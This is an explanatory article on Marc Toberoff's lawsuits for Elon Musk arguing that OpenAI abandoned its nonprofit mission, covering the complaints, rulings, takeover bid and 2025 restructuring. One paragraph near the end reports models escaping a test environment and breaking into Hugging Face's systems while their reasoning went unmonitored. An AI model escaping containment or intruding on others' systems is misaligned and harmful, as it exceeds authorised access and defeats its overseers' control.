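# Marc Toberoff's argument that OpenAI abandoned its nonprofit mission

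## The nonprofit promise and the two complaints of 2024

Marc Toberoff is an American copyright lawyer and film producer who filed Elon Musk's federal lawsuit against OpenAI in August 2024. He is known for helping writers and their heirs take back rights from Hollywood studios. He recovered the copyright in the *Friday the 13th* script for its screenwriter, Victor Miller, but lost a long fight with Warner Bros. to win back Superman for the heirs of the character's creators. For Musk, he argued that OpenAI was a charity whose leaders had used its assets to enrich themselves and benefit Microsoft. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, which left that argument undecided.

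### A charity with companies underneath it

OpenAI began as OpenAI, Inc., a nonprofit corporation registered in Delaware on 8 December 2015. Its founders announced it three days later, with Musk and Sam Altman, then president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, as co-chairs and Greg Brockman as chief technology officer. Both of Musk's lawsuits rely heavily on its two-page certificate of incorporation. Under the certificate, the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person", and its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes. If it closes, any remaining assets must go to another charity or to government. It has no shares and no members, so nobody owns it. The wording on openness is softer. OpenAI would try to open-source its technology for the public's benefit "when applicable", which leaves it considerable discretion.

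Starting in 2018, OpenAI set up companies under the nonprofit to raise outside money. It announced the main one, OpenAI, L.P., in March 2019 as a "capped-profit" company, in which an investor could earn up to a fixed multiple of the original stake (for instance, a hundred times). The nonprofit controlled the company through a wholly owned general partner, and the term sheet advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $1 billion, according to *The Overlord's Underdog* (2026), Dotan's magazine profile of Toberoff. In September 2020, Microsoft took an exclusive license to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. By late 2023, it had committed $13 billion, by Toberoff's figures.

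A charitable trust is a legal duty to use assets only for the charitable purpose for which they were given. Standing is a person's right to bring a particular claim to court. Shareholders can sue a company that wastes its money, but a charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are the public, none of whom has personally lost anything. State law therefore usually leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who acts for the public. This also spares charities lawsuits from every disappointed donor. For OpenAI, that meant the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Jill Horwitz, a law professor at Northwestern, told Dotan that if OpenAI neglects its purpose, that is "a harm to the public, not to Elon Musk". The federal court later had to consider whether a donor could sue anyway.

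### The suit Toberoff did not write

Musk first sued on 29 February 2024, in San Francisco Superior Court. The law firm Irell & Manella signed the complaint, not Toberoff. Musk's state *Complaint* (2024) named Altman, Brockman, the nonprofit and seven affiliated companies as defendants. It did not name Microsoft, although much of its account portrayed Microsoft as a wrongdoer.

Irell's lawyers built the case on what they called the Founding Agreement, a deal that Musk, Altman and Brockman had allegedly struck in 2015. Under it, OpenAI would be a nonprofit developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of humanity, rather than for a company seeking to maximize shareholder profits. It would also be open source, withholding technology only where safety required it.

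Five claims followed:

- **Breach of contract** treated the Founding Agreement as a binding deal that the defendants had broken.
- **Promissory estoppel** is the fallback when there is no contract: a court may enforce a promise if someone reasonably relied on it and lost by doing so.
- **Breach of fiduciary duty** rested on a duty to use Musk's contributions for the purposes for which he made them. He put those at more than $44 million; Fortune (2026) later gave about $38 million.
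- **Unfair business practices** concerned soliciting donations under a false pretense.
- **Accounting** asked the court to make OpenAI show what had become of the money.

Musk asked the court to order OpenAI to keep publishing its research and stop using the nonprofit's assets for anyone's private gain. He promised to give any damages to charity.

The fiduciary claim is the closest of the five to charity law. Brakman Reiser (2024), a professor at Brooklyn Law School, summarized it as alleging that OpenAI used its assets, including Musk's donations, for private rather than charitable ends. The claim also faces the standing problem. Brakman Reiser was unsure that Musk was the right person to raise it, according to Beaty and O'Brien's (2024) report on the suit for the Associated Press.

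A more basic problem with the contract claim was that nobody could point to a contract. Irell's lawyers offered the certificate of incorporation and a set of emails. In the most important email, from June 2015, Altman proposed a lab whose technology would belong to "the foundation" and serve "the good of the world". Musk replied, "Agree on all." This exchange is decent evidence that both men had a nonprofit in mind, but poor evidence for the open-source term, since the quoted passages don't mention publishing code. The certificate does address open source, but its "when applicable" is a much weaker promise than one that only safety can override. The certificate is also a document that an incorporator files with the state, not an exchange of promises with a donor.

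The same complaint also makes an argument that doesn't depend on a contract. If OpenAI's conduct is lawful, Irell's lawyers wrote, clever investors will found nonprofits instead of companies, pay for the research with tax-deductible donations, and move the technology into a for-profit venture once it works. By the lawyers' estimate, tax relief would return about fifty cents of every dollar donated. They compared OpenAI to a charity for the Amazon rainforest that sets up a logging company to clear it. The tax example doesn't quite match OpenAI's case, because it assumes that the donors later collect the profit, and Musk held no stake in the for-profit arm. But the underlying grievance, that charitable money had paid for an asset from which private parties now gained, doesn't depend on who those parties were. Of everything in the first suit, it most resembles the case Toberoff went on to argue.

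### Was GPT-4 outside Microsoft's license?

Irell's lawyers did not treat OpenAI's creation of a for-profit arm in 2019 or its licensing of GPT-3 in 2020 as a breach. They alleged that OpenAI had originally set up the arm to fund the nonprofit's mission, and they noted that it had published a detailed paper on GPT-3. Their case therefore depended on a breach in 2023, and they pointed to GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March without disclosing its design.

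They argued that Microsoft's license covers only technology that falls short of AGI, and that GPT-4 is AGI, so it lies outside the license and OpenAI owes it to the public. But the nonprofit's board decides when AGI has arrived, and they argued that a board remade with Microsoft's help would never announce it.

The limit on the license is the best-supported step in this argument. OpenAI's website said AGI was excluded from its commercial terms with Microsoft, "which only apply to pre-AGI technology". Irell's lawyers quoted the website rather than the license, but OpenAI was unlikely to contradict its own website on this point.

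The claim that GPT-4 is AGI is far weaker. Irell's lawyers cited its exam results, which included the 90th percentile on the bar exam, the 99th on the verbal section of the GRE (a graduate admissions test), and 77% on an advanced sommelier test. They also quoted Microsoft researchers who had written that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. That wording is hedged, and an incomplete version of AGI would ordinarily not yet count as AGI. The lawyers introduced AGI loosely, as a machine with intelligence for a wide variety of tasks, like a human. OpenAI's website defined it more strictly, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". A system could pass exams and handle a wide variety of tasks without being autonomous or outperforming humans at most work. The lawyers themselves mentioned that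 such models are limited because they produce text piece by piece and cannot backtrack, and suggested that a rumored OpenAI project called Q* had a stronger claim to be AGI.

Even if GPT-4 did qualify, it would not automatically fall outside the license, because the arrangement left that decision to the nonprofit's board. Musk, who was not a party to the license, was asking a judge to make a technical finding that the board had not made, in a dispute between two other organizations.

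On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Altman, stating that he "was not consistently candid in his communications". Irell's lawyers described what followed as a capture. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offered Altman and Brockman a new lab and made clear that OpenAI staff could follow them at the same salary. Microsoft had so far paid only a fraction of a $10 billion commitment, and it supplied the cloud computing on which OpenAI depended. A lawyer for OpenAI warned Helen Toner, a board member and AI policy researcher, that the directors might face claims for breaching their duties to investors. Irell's lawyers pointed out that this board had never owed investors such duties. Altman returned on 21 November. Toner, Tasha McCauley and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever left the board, Adam D'Angelo stayed, and the new members included Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Microsoft gained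 an observer's seat.

Much of this was public knowledge. The allegation that Altman picked the new directors himself, with Microsoft's blessing, was made "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for what a plaintiff suspects but cannot yet prove. Even if it is true, the episode shows only a motive for silence about AGI. The old board, which Irell's lawyers praised for its expertise and lack of financial interest, served for eight months after GPT-4's release, and the lawyers did not allege that it had found GPT-4 to be AGI either. If the disinterested directors never made that finding, the new directors' failure to make it is weak evidence that Microsoft had captured them.

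### OpenAI's answer and the withdrawal

OpenAI's lawyers called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent" in a court filing that Fortune (2024) covered in March. They denied that any Founding Agreement existed, and OpenAI cited Musk's own emails as evidence that he had favored a for-profit. Dotan reports that, by OpenAI's account, all three founders had agreed that the organization needed a for-profit structure, and Musk had suggested attaching it to Tesla as its "cash cow". He left when that plan fell through. In January 2018, before leaving, he had written that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

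Irell's lawyers had left the Tesla idea out of their complaint, but they included a 2017 email in which Musk told the others, "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit." Together, the messages suggest that Musk objected more to other people running a for-profit than to the for-profit form itself. That weakens his claim that he bargained for a nonprofit. It matters less to the charity argument, because a founder cannot release property that the certificate had already dedicated to a public purpose by changing his mind.

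Musk dropped the case in June 2024, a day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, so no judge ruled on these claims. He gave no reason. He dropped it without prejudice, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, so he could sue again. An explanation appeared almost two years later in Dotan's profile. Toberoff had just begun advising Musk's team on the recommendation of the Hollywood agent Ari Emanuel. He wanted to bring a new and bigger case and feared that a ruling against Musk would weaken it, so at six in the morning he told the team by phone to "Pull it now!" If that account is complete, Toberoff doubted that the contract case would succeed.

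### Toberoff's version: fraud

Toberoff filed the new complaint on 5 August 2024 in the federal court for Northern California. He said the earlier suit had "lacked teeth", and told Reuters that it was a "goldfish" and his own "a great white". The new complaint ran to 83 pages and fifteen counts. It named twenty-one affiliated companies as defendants, up from seven in the first suit, but still not Microsoft.

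ABC News, under the headline *Elon Musk sues OpenAI*, presented the new suit as a renewal of the old claims, which is fair as far as the facts go. Musk's federal *Complaint* (2024) contains the same 2015 emails, the same certificate and the same account of the board crisis, with more on Altman's alleged lies to the directors. It also repeats the GPT-4 argument, including the word "incomplete", and keeps the contract claims as counts six to eight. The main change is that Irell had argued that the founders made a deal and broke it in 2023, while Toberoff argues that Altman never meant it and that the nonprofit was "hot-air philanthropy", the hook for a "long con".

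The second complaint changes what the plaintiff has to prove as well as the tone. Toberoff's first count is promissory fraud, which means making a promise with no intention of keeping it, in order to get someone to act on it. Because the wrong is the lie itself, the plaintiff does not have to produce a signed agreement, which was missing here, or show that the parties settled its terms. He has to show a promise, an intention at the time to break it, reasonable reliance and a loss. Emails that look weak as a contract can still count as promises.

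In exchange, Toberoff took on a harder burden of proof. Someone who sincerely promises to run a charity in 2015 and changes his mind in 2019 has not committed promissory fraud. Toberoff therefore had to prove what Altman and Brockman intended at the start, and most of what he pleaded came later: the 2017 proposals to go for-profit, the companies, and the secrecy around GPT-4. His own chronology weakens the claim, because OpenAI released GPT-2 in full in 2019 and published a detailed paper on GPT-3 in 2020, which would be odd if its founders had planned a fraud from the start. Toberoff's answer was that the early work had little commercial value, so giving it away cost nothing. That is possible, though sincere people would have done the same. Fortune (2024) likewise expected a plan to defraud Musk at the founding to be hard to prove without clear evidence. Calderón Gómez, a legal expert it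 interviewed, thought Musk would do better as a cofounder who had signed a binding document than as a donor, and would have "a very strong case" if he could produce such a document.

Toberoff did concede that Musk had "briefly toyed" with using Tesla as a source of cash while keeping the nonprofit "in good hands" and its mission intact. It was sensible to admit this before OpenAI could raise it, but the admission makes it harder to present Musk as someone who would never have given money to anything with a profit motive.

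The racketeering claims exposed the defendants to triple damages. They were civil claims under RICO, a US law against running an enterprise through a pattern of listed crimes, such as wire fraud. In these counts, which legalpdf reprinted in *Elon Musk Accuses OpenAI Leaders of Conspiring to Violate RICO Laws* (2024), Musk alleged that Altman and Brockman had passed OpenAI off as an open-source nonprofit while secretly running it for profit, and had hidden this so well that he could not have found out. That last allegation bears on the filing deadline. But OpenAI had announced the for-profit arm publicly in March 2019, and Irell's lawyers had even quoted Musk's reaction, a request that Altman "be explicit that I have no financial interest in the for-profit arm". Musk plainly knew that the arm existed, so if the founders concealed anything from him, it was what the arm was for and who stood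 to gain from it.

The false advertising counts, one under federal law and one under California law, alleged deception of the public rather than of Musk through emails. Toberoff cited the founders' promotion of OpenAI's humanitarian purpose on its website and on social media. These counts also do not require a contract.

The August complaint comes closest to ordinary charity law in its allegations of self-dealing. The certificate bars the nonprofit's income and assets from benefiting any director or officer. Toberoff alleged that Altman had steered OpenAI into business with companies in which he held stakes: a content deal with Reddit, after which his shares gained $69 million, and a $51 million order for chips from a start-up called Rain AI. But Toberoff conceded that there was "little concern" in using a for-profit entity to raise money for a nonprofit, and that the issue was "one of degree".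 That gives up the simpler argument that any for-profit arm betrays the charity, and leaves a court to decide where the limit lies.

Toberoff's evidence of how far OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission was mixed. He compared the nonprofit's reported 2022 revenue of $44,485 with the hundreds of millions of dollars that OpenAI as a whole reportedly brought in a year later. The contrast is striking, but a structure that puts the commercial work in subsidiaries would produce it whether or not anyone had looted the charity. Judging that would require knowing what the nonprofit received for its technology and staff, and how much control it kept. Toberoff described a plundered charity, but none of the fifteen counts was for breach of charitable trust.

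OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in October 2024, citing 82 precedents. According to Fortune (2024), its lawyers described the Founding Agreement as a "carcass" that had lost its capital letters, been "shunted to the back of the complaint" and been padded with allegations of fraud and racketeering. They were right about its position, since breach of express contract had moved from the first claim to the sixth. But the fraud claim at the front rests on the same emails and certificate, and a judge who found them too vague to form a contract could still read them as promises.

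## The attempt to stop OpenAI's conversion, November 2024 to October 2025

In late 2024, OpenAI was planning to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It would turn the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose, and remove the caps on investors' returns. According to *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*, a February 2025 article in the newsletter Obsolete, investors had put in $6.6 billion that October and could ask for it back if the change did not happen within two years.

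Toberoff's August complaint had only anticipated such a conversion. On 14 November 2024 he filed an amended complaint with 107 pages and twenty-six counts. For the first time, it included a count for breach of charitable trust and named Microsoft as a defendant. The complaint also named Reid Hoffman, who had sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft, and Deannah (Dee) Templeton, the Microsoft employee who had held the observer's seat at OpenAI. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, and xAI, the AI company Musk had started in 2023, joined Musk as plaintiffs.

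Toberoff conceded in the new complaint that some of the promises to Musk and the public were "matters of degree". But he argued that OpenAI's commitment to investors to convert fully showed that it was no longer acting in good faith as a charity. OpenAI (2025) denied this in its answer, saying that the nonprofit would continue to exist and would exchange its economic interest in the for-profit arm for shares in the public benefit corporation.

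### The antitrust claims

With xAI as a plaintiff, Musk's side could claim harm to a competitor as well as to a donor. It alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had told investors not to fund OpenAI's rivals. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a few kinds as illegal without studying the market. One is a group boycott, in which competitors agree to cut off a rival's money, supplies or customers. A group boycott can also involve one dominant firm pressuring its investors or suppliers, but those firms must have agreed with one another. It would not be enough for OpenAI to have made the same demand of each investor separately.

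Altman denied in a signed declaration that investors had to shun competitors. He said that some investors would have ongoing access to OpenAI's confidential information, and would lose it if they made non-passive investments in a competitor. Those terms would still give an investor a reason to avoid xAI, but they are much milder than an ultimatum and have an obvious business purpose. The defendants also pointed out that Microsoft's large stake in OpenAI did not prove that the two had agreed to a boycott.

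The other theory concerned shared directors. Under the Clayton Act, another antitrust law, the same person may not be a director or officer of two competing corporations above a certain size. Hoffman had been on Microsoft's board since 2017 and was on OpenAI's from March 2018 to March 2023. Templeton was a nonvoting observer on OpenAI's board from November 2023 to July 2024. The defendants replied that both had left before Toberoff brought the claim. The claim was also hard to reconcile with the rest of his complaint, because the Clayton Act rule applies only to competitors and the complaint described OpenAI as "fast becoming a fully for-profit subsidiary of Microsoft".

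### The request for an injunction

On 29 November 2024, Musk's side asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that restricts a party's actions until the case is decided. It would have barred any agreement with investors not to fund rivals, and any sharing of directors or of sensitive information obtained through shared directors. It would also have stopped the conversion and any transfer of OpenAI's important assets, and barred OpenAI from doing business with any entity in which a defendant had a material financial interest. Read literally, the last request could have covered much of OpenAI's business with Microsoft.

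Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard the motion on 4 February 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit*, she told Toberoff that his wording "would effectively have me running the business". She also asked why Musk would give $45 million without a written contract. Toberoff answered that Musk had been close to Altman, and pointed to their emails and text messages.

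By then, several outsiders to the case had filed written arguments, called amicus briefs. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, filed one in December supporting Musk's position. According to Obsolete's summary, Encode argued that OpenAI would replace a duty to humanity with a duty to balance the public benefit against stockholders' financial interests. Encode also called control over the development of AGI a "priceless" charitable asset that the nonprofit should not sell at any price. Toberoff did not go as far, and would soon name a price.

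Kathleen Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, filed a brief the same month to explain her powers. She would review whether the restructuring impaired OpenAI's charitable purpose, whether the new company would keep to that purpose, whether the directors were meeting their duties, and whether the deal passed Delaware's "entire fairness" test. She did not endorse Musk's suit, but her brief indicated that OpenAI would need her approval whatever the suit's outcome. In January, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department argued, without taking a side on the facts, that a director's resignation does not by itself end an antitrust claim over shared boards.

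In April, after the injunction ruling, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief through the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. They argued that the nonprofit's control was central to the mission, that OpenAI had used it to recruit people, and that giving it up would betray both the mission and those recruits. One of them called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about his part in making departing employees sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements. The employees had no rival company to promote, and in that respect their account of what OpenAI had promised was better evidence than Musk's own complaints. But Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief because it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions. It had no effect on her rulings, though the employees could still be useful as witnesses.

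### The March 2025 ruling

To win a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff must show that it is likely to succeed at trial, that it is likely to suffer harm that money cannot later repair, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction would benefit the public. Federal courts in California apply these requirements on a sliding scale. If the hardships tip sharply toward the plaintiff, "serious questions" about the merits can be enough in place of likely success, provided that irreparable harm is still likely and the public would benefit.

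Gonzalez Rogers denied all four requests on 4 March 2025 in *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). To show an investor boycott, xAI relied on three newspaper articles, which she gave little weight as hearsay, and it admitted that it could not produce a declaration from any investor. Its finance chief described one investor who had stayed away, but only in the reply papers, which was too late. xAI also could not easily claim irreparable harm after raising more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors. She took no position on whether the boycott had happened.

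The claim about shared directors failed on standing. A defendant cannot usually escape a lawsuit by stopping the disputed conduct after the plaintiff files, but here the conduct had ended when Templeton left, four months before Toberoff added the claim. His original complaint came within a month of her departure but did not include it. The self-dealing claim also failed on standing. Under California law, only the attorney general, people the attorney general authorizes, and a charity's current members, directors and officers can bring such a claim, and Musk and Zilis were none of these.

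The request to stop the conversion came much closer to succeeding. Gonzalez Rogers called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. If they had, she wrote, an injunction would serve the public, and it would not be unfair to hold Altman and Brockman to their early commitments. She also agreed that a nonprofit causes "significant and irreparable harm" when it uses the public's money to fund its conversion into a for-profit. Under the sliding scale, a toss-up might have been enough if the other factors had clearly favored Musk. But she treated those factors as depending on the same unanswered question, so they could not offset the doubt about the trust. She offered instead a quick trial on this claim in the fall of 2025.

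The Washington Times (2025) reported that lawyers for both sides said they were pleased with the ruling. Joseph Grundfest, a law professor at Stanford, took the judge to mean that there "might well be" both a charitable trust and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputed similarly hopeful readings. Its caution seems right, because Gonzalez Rogers's comments on the public interest and the balance of hardships were conditional on a trust that she had not found to exist.

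### What survived the 2025 rulings

The quick trial did not happen that fall. Daily Journal's *Judge allows key fraud claim in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Microsoft* reported in May that the case would go to trial in two phases, beginning in 2026. Gonzalez Rogers adopted OpenAI's proposal for which claims to hear first and put the rest on hold. Her rulings of March, May and August 2025 left the case as follows:

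| Claim | What Gonzalez Rogers did |
|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Let it proceed against Altman, Brockman and the nonprofit |
| Fraud and constructive fraud | Let them proceed against the same three |
| Implied contract | Let it proceed against Altman and the nonprofit |
| Unjust enrichment | Let it proceed against Altman, Brockman, the nonprofit and Microsoft |
| Interference with contract; aiding a breach of fiduciary duty | Let them proceed against Microsoft, but not the for-profit arm |
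| Express contract; aiding fraud; false advertising under California law | Dismissed them in May |
| Self-dealing and other claims brought on the nonprofit's behalf | Dismissed them in March and May for lack of standing |
| Shared directors | Dismissed it in March for lack of standing |
| Racketeering; breach of the implied duty of good faith | Dismissed them in May, allowed a second try, and dismissed them for good in August |
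| Investor boycott; false advertising under federal law | Dismissed Musk's claims and left xAI's for later |

Gonzalez Rogers (2025) gave her reasons on 1 May in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*. On a motion to dismiss, a judge asks only whether the alleged facts would amount to a valid claim if true, so letting a claim proceed does not indicate that it will succeed.

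The judge held that the emails did not form an express contract, which ended the attempt to treat the Founding Agreement as one. But she found that Musk had adequately alleged an implied contract, which rests on how the parties behaved. The California false advertising claim failed because Musk had agreed to fund OpenAI in June 2015, six months before the public statements that had allegedly misled him, and had helped write some of those statements.

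The claim that Microsoft aided fraud failed because the alleged false promises were made between 2015 and early 2019, before Microsoft became involved in July 2019. The claim that it helped breach a charitable trust survived, because a trust can be breached long after a donor creates it. The trust theory was therefore more useful to Toberoff against Microsoft than the fraud theory that had led his first complaint.

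The racketeering claims failed even after they were amended. MLex's *Microsoft, OpenAI win dismissal of claims in Musk's US case* (2025) reports that founding subsidiaries and developing technology are not among the crimes listed in the racketeering law, and that the amended claims still lacked detail about the alleged pattern of racketeering.

OpenAI also argued that the three-year deadline for the fraud claim had passed, because Altman had emailed Musk in 2019 about the first for-profit entity. Gonzalez Rogers would not dismiss the claim on that ground. She wrote that the email did not concern the nonprofit itself, whose status was the subject of the alleged promises. She left the question of the deadline for trial.

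### The $97.4 billion bid

On 10 February 2025, six days after the injunction hearing, Toberoff sent OpenAI's board a $97.375 billion offer for all the nonprofit's assets. He was acting for xAI and a group of investors including Baron Capital, Valor Equity Partners and Joe Lonsdale's 8VC. Fortune (2025) also listed Ari Emanuel, the agent who had recommended Toberoff to Musk's team.

Toberoff presented the offer as a matter of charity law. In a statement quoted in Law360's *Elon Musk-Led Group Makes $97.4B OpenAI Takeover Bid*, he said that if the board was determined to become fully for-profit, "it is vital that the charity be fairly compensated" for losing "control over the most transformative technology of our time". A charity that gives up an asset must get fair value for it. Usually nobody knows how much control of such a company would sell for, because no one has tried to buy it. An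 outside cash offer provides a figure, and a board that then accepts less from insiders has to explain why.

Obsolete cited a report from late January that the nonprofit might receive only about $30 billion. Buyers typically pay a premium of 20 to 30 percent for control of a company, and sometimes as much as 70 percent. At the $300 billion valuation OpenAI was then discussing, control alone would be worth $60 billion to $210 billion. These percentages come from ordinary companies, so they are a rough guide at best, but even the low end is twice the reported payment. The nonprofit was also entitled to all profits above the investors' caps.

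Two days later, Musk's lawyers offered to withdraw the bid if the board halted the conversion and took "the 'for sale' sign off its assets", according to a court filing quoted in TheWrap's *Elon Musk Says He Will Drop $97.4 Billion Bid for OpenAI*. Otherwise, they wrote, the charity should get what an independent buyer would pay. On 14 February the board unanimously rejected the bid. "OpenAI is not for sale," said Bret Taylor, its chairman. Toberoff replied that the board members were selling it "to themselves at a fraction of what Musk has offered", in a statement quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI board rejects Musk's $97.4 billion bid to control company* (2025).

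Toberoff had a good point about price, but Musk was poorly placed to make it because he was asking a court to forbid any transfer of the nonprofit's assets while offering to buy all of them for a group that included his own AI company. Gonzalez Rogers did not need the bid to decide the injunction motion, but she noted that it undermined Musk's claim of irreparable harm.

On 9 April OpenAI filed counterclaims against Musk and xAI for unfair competition and interfering with its business relationships. OpenAI called the bid a sham. The bid letter contained no evidence of financing and based the price partly on financial projections that OpenAI had never given the bidders. Ron Baron, one of the backers, had said on CNBC that he had committed only $5 million, and had suggested that the aim was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. By OpenAI's account, Toberoff gave the letter to the *Wall Street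 Journal* before the board received it, and the board then had to pay for legal and financial advice on an offer it considered fake.

Baron's remarks and the missing financing are serious evidence that the bidders did not mean to honor their offer. They also weaken Toberoff's argument about fair value, since such an offer is a poor guide to what an asset is worth. OpenAI's claim that the price was a joke about 974 Praf, a character in a novel by Iain Banks, is much less convincing, because the figure in the letter has to be rounded to get 974.

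In May, Musk's lawyers argued that letters to government officials and opposing counsel are protected, according to MLex's *Musk moves to dismiss OpenAI counterclaims in US suit over for-profit status* (2025). They relied on the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, which shields people who petition the government, and on California's litigation privilege, which shields statements made for a lawsuit. Gonzalez Rogers let the counterclaims go ahead on 12 August, without finding that the bid was a sham. She ruled that the privilege did not cover promoting the bid in the media because this was too far removed from courtroom advocacy, according to Mealey's' *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025).

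### The restructuring

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could have solved Musk's standing problem by joining the suit or authorizing him to bring the self-dealing claim. While waiting for Bonta to decide, Toberoff named him as an involuntary defendant. In April 2025 Bonta's office declined to join, saying it did not see how Musk's action served the state's public interest. The decision reflected the office's view of Musk more than its view of OpenAI, whose plans Bonta was reviewing himself.

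OpenAI changed those plans on 5 May. The for-profit arm would still become a PBC, but the nonprofit would keep control of it. Toberoff said the same day that the suit would continue, because charitable assets would still pass to private parties, including Altman, OpenAI's investors and Microsoft. Musk's lawyers called the plan a "cosmetic restructuring", according to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*.

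"Cosmetic" understates the change in control, which had been the subject of Toberoff's own bid. If the nonprofit keeps the power to choose the company's directors, the insiders are no longer buying that power at a low price. The word fits the financial terms better. Investors could still profit, now without a cap, and the nonprofit would still give up its right to all profits above the caps in exchange for shares. Whether that trade was fair depends on how many shares the nonprofit received and how much OpenAI eventually earns.

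OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit received 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and Microsoft 27 percent. Bonta and Jennings allowed it to go ahead after securing twenty concessions, which Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, has tracked since. Among the most important:

- On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests.
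- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release.
- The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them.
- Within a year, the nonprofit must have at least two directors who do not also sit on the PBC's board.
- The PBC must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and report publicly each year on progress toward the mission.

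These conditions gave the public more than Musk's injunction motion had, but they work only if the nonprofit uses its powers. There is some evidence that it does. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified at the 2026 trial that the committee had formally asked for two models to be delayed, and that its requests for information had delayed others.

The group's September 2026 assessment was otherwise mostly critical. Ten months after the restructuring, Kolter was still the only director on the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the PBC's, and OpenAI had added two people to both boards. The nonprofit had no chief executive, and the group found no public sign of any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. OpenAI could have such staff without announcing them, but the lack of a second nonprofit-only director is a matter of record. OpenAI still had until late October to appoint one, and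 its first annual report had not yet come out.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test weeks earlier and advised that stopping it "was not required". The company also acknowledged that it had not been monitoring the models' written reasoning during those tests. Not For Private Gain questioned whether OpenAI was honoring the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. The incident was plainly a failure of oversight, but a careless decision does not by itself break the rule, which limits what directors may consider. Proving a breach would require knowing what the committee heard before the attack and why the company let the tests continue, and OpenAI had made neither public.

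## Whether a charitable trust existed and whether Musk could enforce it

Musk's lawsuit continued after the deal with the attorneys general, though it had already narrowed. On 9 October 2025 Musk dropped his implied contract claim, the last contract claim against OpenAI based on the alleged Founding Agreement. Gonzalez Rogers had made him choose between that claim and unjust enrichment. Eight days later OpenAI (2025) asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that is available when no important fact is in real dispute. The motion covered the four claims OpenAI still faced in the first phase: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment.

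Of these claims, the trust claim was closest to Toberoff's public argument. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), he looked forward to a jury confirming that Altman took Musk's gifts "knowing full well they had to be used for the public's benefit". To win, Musk had to show that he gave money for a stated charitable purpose, that the gifts bound OpenAI to that purpose, and that OpenAI's leaders used the assets for something else. He also had to show that the law allows him, not just the state, to sue over such a breach.

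### How much Musk gave, and through whom

Musk's figure for his donations fell over the years. He wrote on X in 2023 that he had given $100 million. He put the total at more than $44 million in his first complaint, and Toberoff later put it at about $45 million. Musk testified that it was $38 million "in strict monetary terms", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

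Gonzalez Rogers had used the same $38 million figure in her January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). That total includes $12.7 million in office rent, paid between September 2016 and September 2020. The other $25 million or so came mostly from quarterly gifts of $5 million in 2016 and 2017. She did not explain the $6 million gap between her figure and the complaint's. Musk also bought Teslas for four OpenAI employees, but those would account for very little of the gap. Her lower figure is safer to use because neither side disputed it by then.

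Musk told the jury that he had also contributed his ideas and reputation, and that OpenAI would not exist without him. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that a trust has to hold property, and that time and reputation are not property.

OpenAI's launch announcement said its donors had committed $1 billion, far more than any of these sums. Bloomberg described the $1 billion as Musk's own commitment. OpenAI received $133.2 million in donations from 2016 to 2020, of which Musk supplied a little over a quarter. The shortfall embarrassed him at trial, but it has little bearing on the trust claim, because a charity must use the money it receives properly even if the donor promised more.

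The way Musk gave the money was a bigger legal problem. He first gave through YC.org, OpenAI's fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that accepts tax-deductible gifts for a project still waiting for its own tax exemption. He later gave through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and can advise where the money goes, but the fund owns the money and does not have to follow the advice.

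OpenAI therefore argued that Musk had never donated the cash to it. It relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab*, a 2022 case in which the federal appeals court for the western states rejected a donor's suit against his own fund over the fees it charged. Gonzalez Rogers found the cases too different, because Pinkert had kept no right to advise on fees, while Musk had advised sending the money to the charity he was now suing. Nobody could point to a time when YC.org or the funds had failed to pass it on.

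Her answer is convincing on who was really behind the gifts. But OpenAI had also argued that Musk could not attach binding conditions to money the funds owned, and that the funds had attached none themselves. She did not address that argument separately, and it is the harder one for Musk to rebut.

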